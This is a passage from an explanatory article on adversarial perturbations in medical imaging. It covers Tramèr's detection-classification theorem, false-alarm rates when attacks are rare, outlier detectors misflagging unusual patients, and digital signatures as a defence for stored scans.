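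The attacker also needs only a crude description of what normal features look like. Yao and colleagues usually modeled the clean retinal features at each layer as a mixture of 64 Gaussians. When they used only one, the average AUC of six detectors rose only from 50.4% to 55.4%.

It is less clear whether this freedom comes from medical content, because the difference in image size could also explain part of the difference in evasion.

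### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector for perturbations of a given size can be used to construct a robust classifier for perturbations half that size. This limits how fragile classification has to be when perturbations can be robustly detected.

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, which either gives a diagnosis or rejects the image. The system is robust on a scan at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts the clean scan and diagnoses it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly diagnoses every altered version within $\epsilon$.

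Take a system that is robust at 1/255, and suppose an attacker has changed a clean scan $x$ by at most 0.5/255 to produce $\hat{x}$. The new classifier first runs the system on $\hat{x}$. If the system gives a diagnosis, the classifier uses it. If the system rejects the image, the classifier searches all the images within 0.5/255 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's diagnosis. The search can't come up empty, because the clean scan is within range and the system accepts it. Any accepted image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

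$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\le \frac{0.5}{255}+\frac{0.5}{255}=\frac{1}{255}$$

The system is robust at that distance from the clean scan, so the diagnosis must be correct.

Applied to the 2019 medical study, the theorem gives a startling figure. On chest X-rays, kernel density separated PGD images from clean ones perfectly, and the classifier was right on 93.99% of clean images. If the budget was 1/255 and the detector did as well against every possible attack, someone could build a classifier with about 94% accuracy at 0.5/255. The actual classifier managed 0.56% at 0.3/255. (An AUC below 100% does not allow this calculation, because the theorem needs the rates of false alarms and missed attacks at a particular threshold.)

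The two figures are compatible because they describe different classifiers. The deployed network is unchanged and still misdiagnoses perturbed scans. Only the combination of network, detector and search is robust, and the search is far too slow to use. If the software accepts only whole brightness steps, the smallest useful case is a detector that is robust at 2/255, which implies a classifier that is robust at 1/255. Each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image could then stay the same or change by one step in either direction, which gives up to $3^{150{,}528}$ images to check. A faster search that follows gradients might miss the right one.

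Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check whether published results are believable. He surveyed 14 detectors for digits and photographs, and the results for 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The LID results on handwritten digits, for example, implied an accuracy of at least 99% at a distance where the best known classifier reached 72%. The most likely explanation is that most of the researchers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks and then treated them as robust to all attacks. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. Roth and colleagues' noise test implied at least 66% accuracy at 4/255, which was believable because the best classifier reached 79%, but adaptive attacks later reduced its detection rate to zero.

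A robust detector for very small perturbations on scans may be possible, since adversarial training already makes X-ray classifiers much harder to fool. Building one would show that the same training data can also produce a robust classifier, at least with unlimited computing time. The fragility of today's medical models would then not be an unavoidable property of scans.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at half the distance can be turned into a detector robust at the full distance, though this again requires an impractical search. The best results with mathematical guarantees closely match this relationship. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier was 39% accurate at a distance of 4/255, and one certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

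### False alarms when attacks are rare

A hospital has to consider how many of a detector's alarms would be real. Suppose that attackers have tampered with 10 of 100,000 scans. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reported average rates close to 95% detection and 3% false alarms. At those rates, the detector would catch 9 or 10 of the tampered scans and wrongly flag about 3,000 clean ones:

$$\frac{0.95\times 10}{0.95\times 10+0.03\times 99{,}990}\approx 0.3\%$$

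Only about one alarm in 317 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most one in about 10,500 clean scans. Showing that it meets this limit would require testing at least about 31,000 clean scans, even with no false alarms, and the medical studies have generally used far fewer.

Whether 3,000 false alarms are too many depends on how the software is used. If it works alone, someone has to read 3,000 extra scans. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, they only have to disregard the software's answer when there is an alarm, which is little extra work. Ma and colleagues point out that faint perturbations matter much less when an expert also reads the image, since the picture looks the same to a person.

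Detectors are also more useful where tampering is already suspected. If the same 10 tampered scans were among 1,000 that an insurer was auditing, the detector would raise about 30 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in four would be real.

### Unusual patients

False alarms may be more common for some patients than for others. Yao and colleagues tested whether the typicality score from their attack could find ordinary abnormalities in images that had not been attacked. They pasted artificial "lesions", made from distorted ellipses with random textures, at random positions in clean images and measured how far the last-layer features were from those of clean images.

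The score separated the altered images from the originals with an AUC of 84.9% for one medium-sized lesion on retinal images and up to 99.7% for three large lesions on chest X-rays. The lesions changed the classifier's diagnosis on only 0.2% to 10.0% of the images. Yao and colleagues excluded those images, so the score detected alterations in images that the classifier still got right.

They present this as a promising way to find abnormal scans, but it suggests that a detector that looks for outliers could mistake an unusual patient's scan for an attack. Scans of patients with a rare disease, an implant or unusual anatomy may also have features far from the average. The size of the problem is uncertain because artificial ellipses are a rough substitute for real disease, but Watson and Al Moubayed's detector made a disproportionate share of its errors on patients with enlarged hearts.

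The evasive attack makes matters worse. A detector that flags only outliers could stop the unusual patient's scan and let the tampered one through.

### What detection still offers

Not every attacker will adapt to a detector. Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD with a free software library, and a dishonest clinic could do the same without knowing that a detector exists. The high detection rates in the medical studies are a reasonable guide to how often such an attacker would be caught, provided the attacker has access to the real classifier. Detection is less reliable when the perturbation is made using another network.

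An insurer could also run a detector over the scans from several years of claims, including any altered before the detector was built. Even a detector that misses half the attacks may expose a clinic that tampers with hundreds of images.

Attackers can also keep trying. Levy and colleagues list this among their methods for defeating defences, because many attacks begin from a random point and a new start can give a different result. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. Attempts on the same scan are unlikely to be fully independent. Each failure also risks an alarm, unless the attacker can practise on a private copy of the detector.

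### Signing scans instead of inspecting them

Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals should put more effort into protecting their networks than into detecting perturbations. An attacker can fool a self-driving car by putting a sticker on a road sign, but usually has to break into a closed system to alter a stored scan. Encrypting network traffic and installing updates would block many of the ways in.

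They also recommend digital signatures. When a scanner produces an image, it computes a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel, and creates a signature by encrypting the hash with a private key that only the scanner holds. Before a radiologist or a diagnostic program uses the image, the workstation decrypts the signature with a public key, computes the hash again and compares the two hashes. If anyone has changed the file, they will not match. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them.

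Making a perturbation fainter helps an attacker evade a feature-based detector but not a signature check, because changing one pixel by a single brightness step changes the hash. The attacker also has no gradient to follow towards a matching code, and unusual anatomy doesn't make a false alarm more likely. However, legitimate resizing or compression would also break the signature, so a hospital would have to verify the original image first or have trusted software sign the new version.

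A signature protects an image only after the scanner signs it. Finlayson and colleagues, who had proposed storing a hash of each image at capture, describe an eye doctor who attaches an adversarial patch to the camera lens. The camera would then sign an image that already contained the attack. A clinic that commits fraud with its own equipment might also control the signing key, so Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a third party could process the raw images.

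Adoption could also be slow. Finlayson and colleagues note that American hospitals use hundreds of different record systems with no shared way of verifying files. They also note that the switch to new diagnostic codes took as long as 15 years and cost major health centres up to $20 million each.
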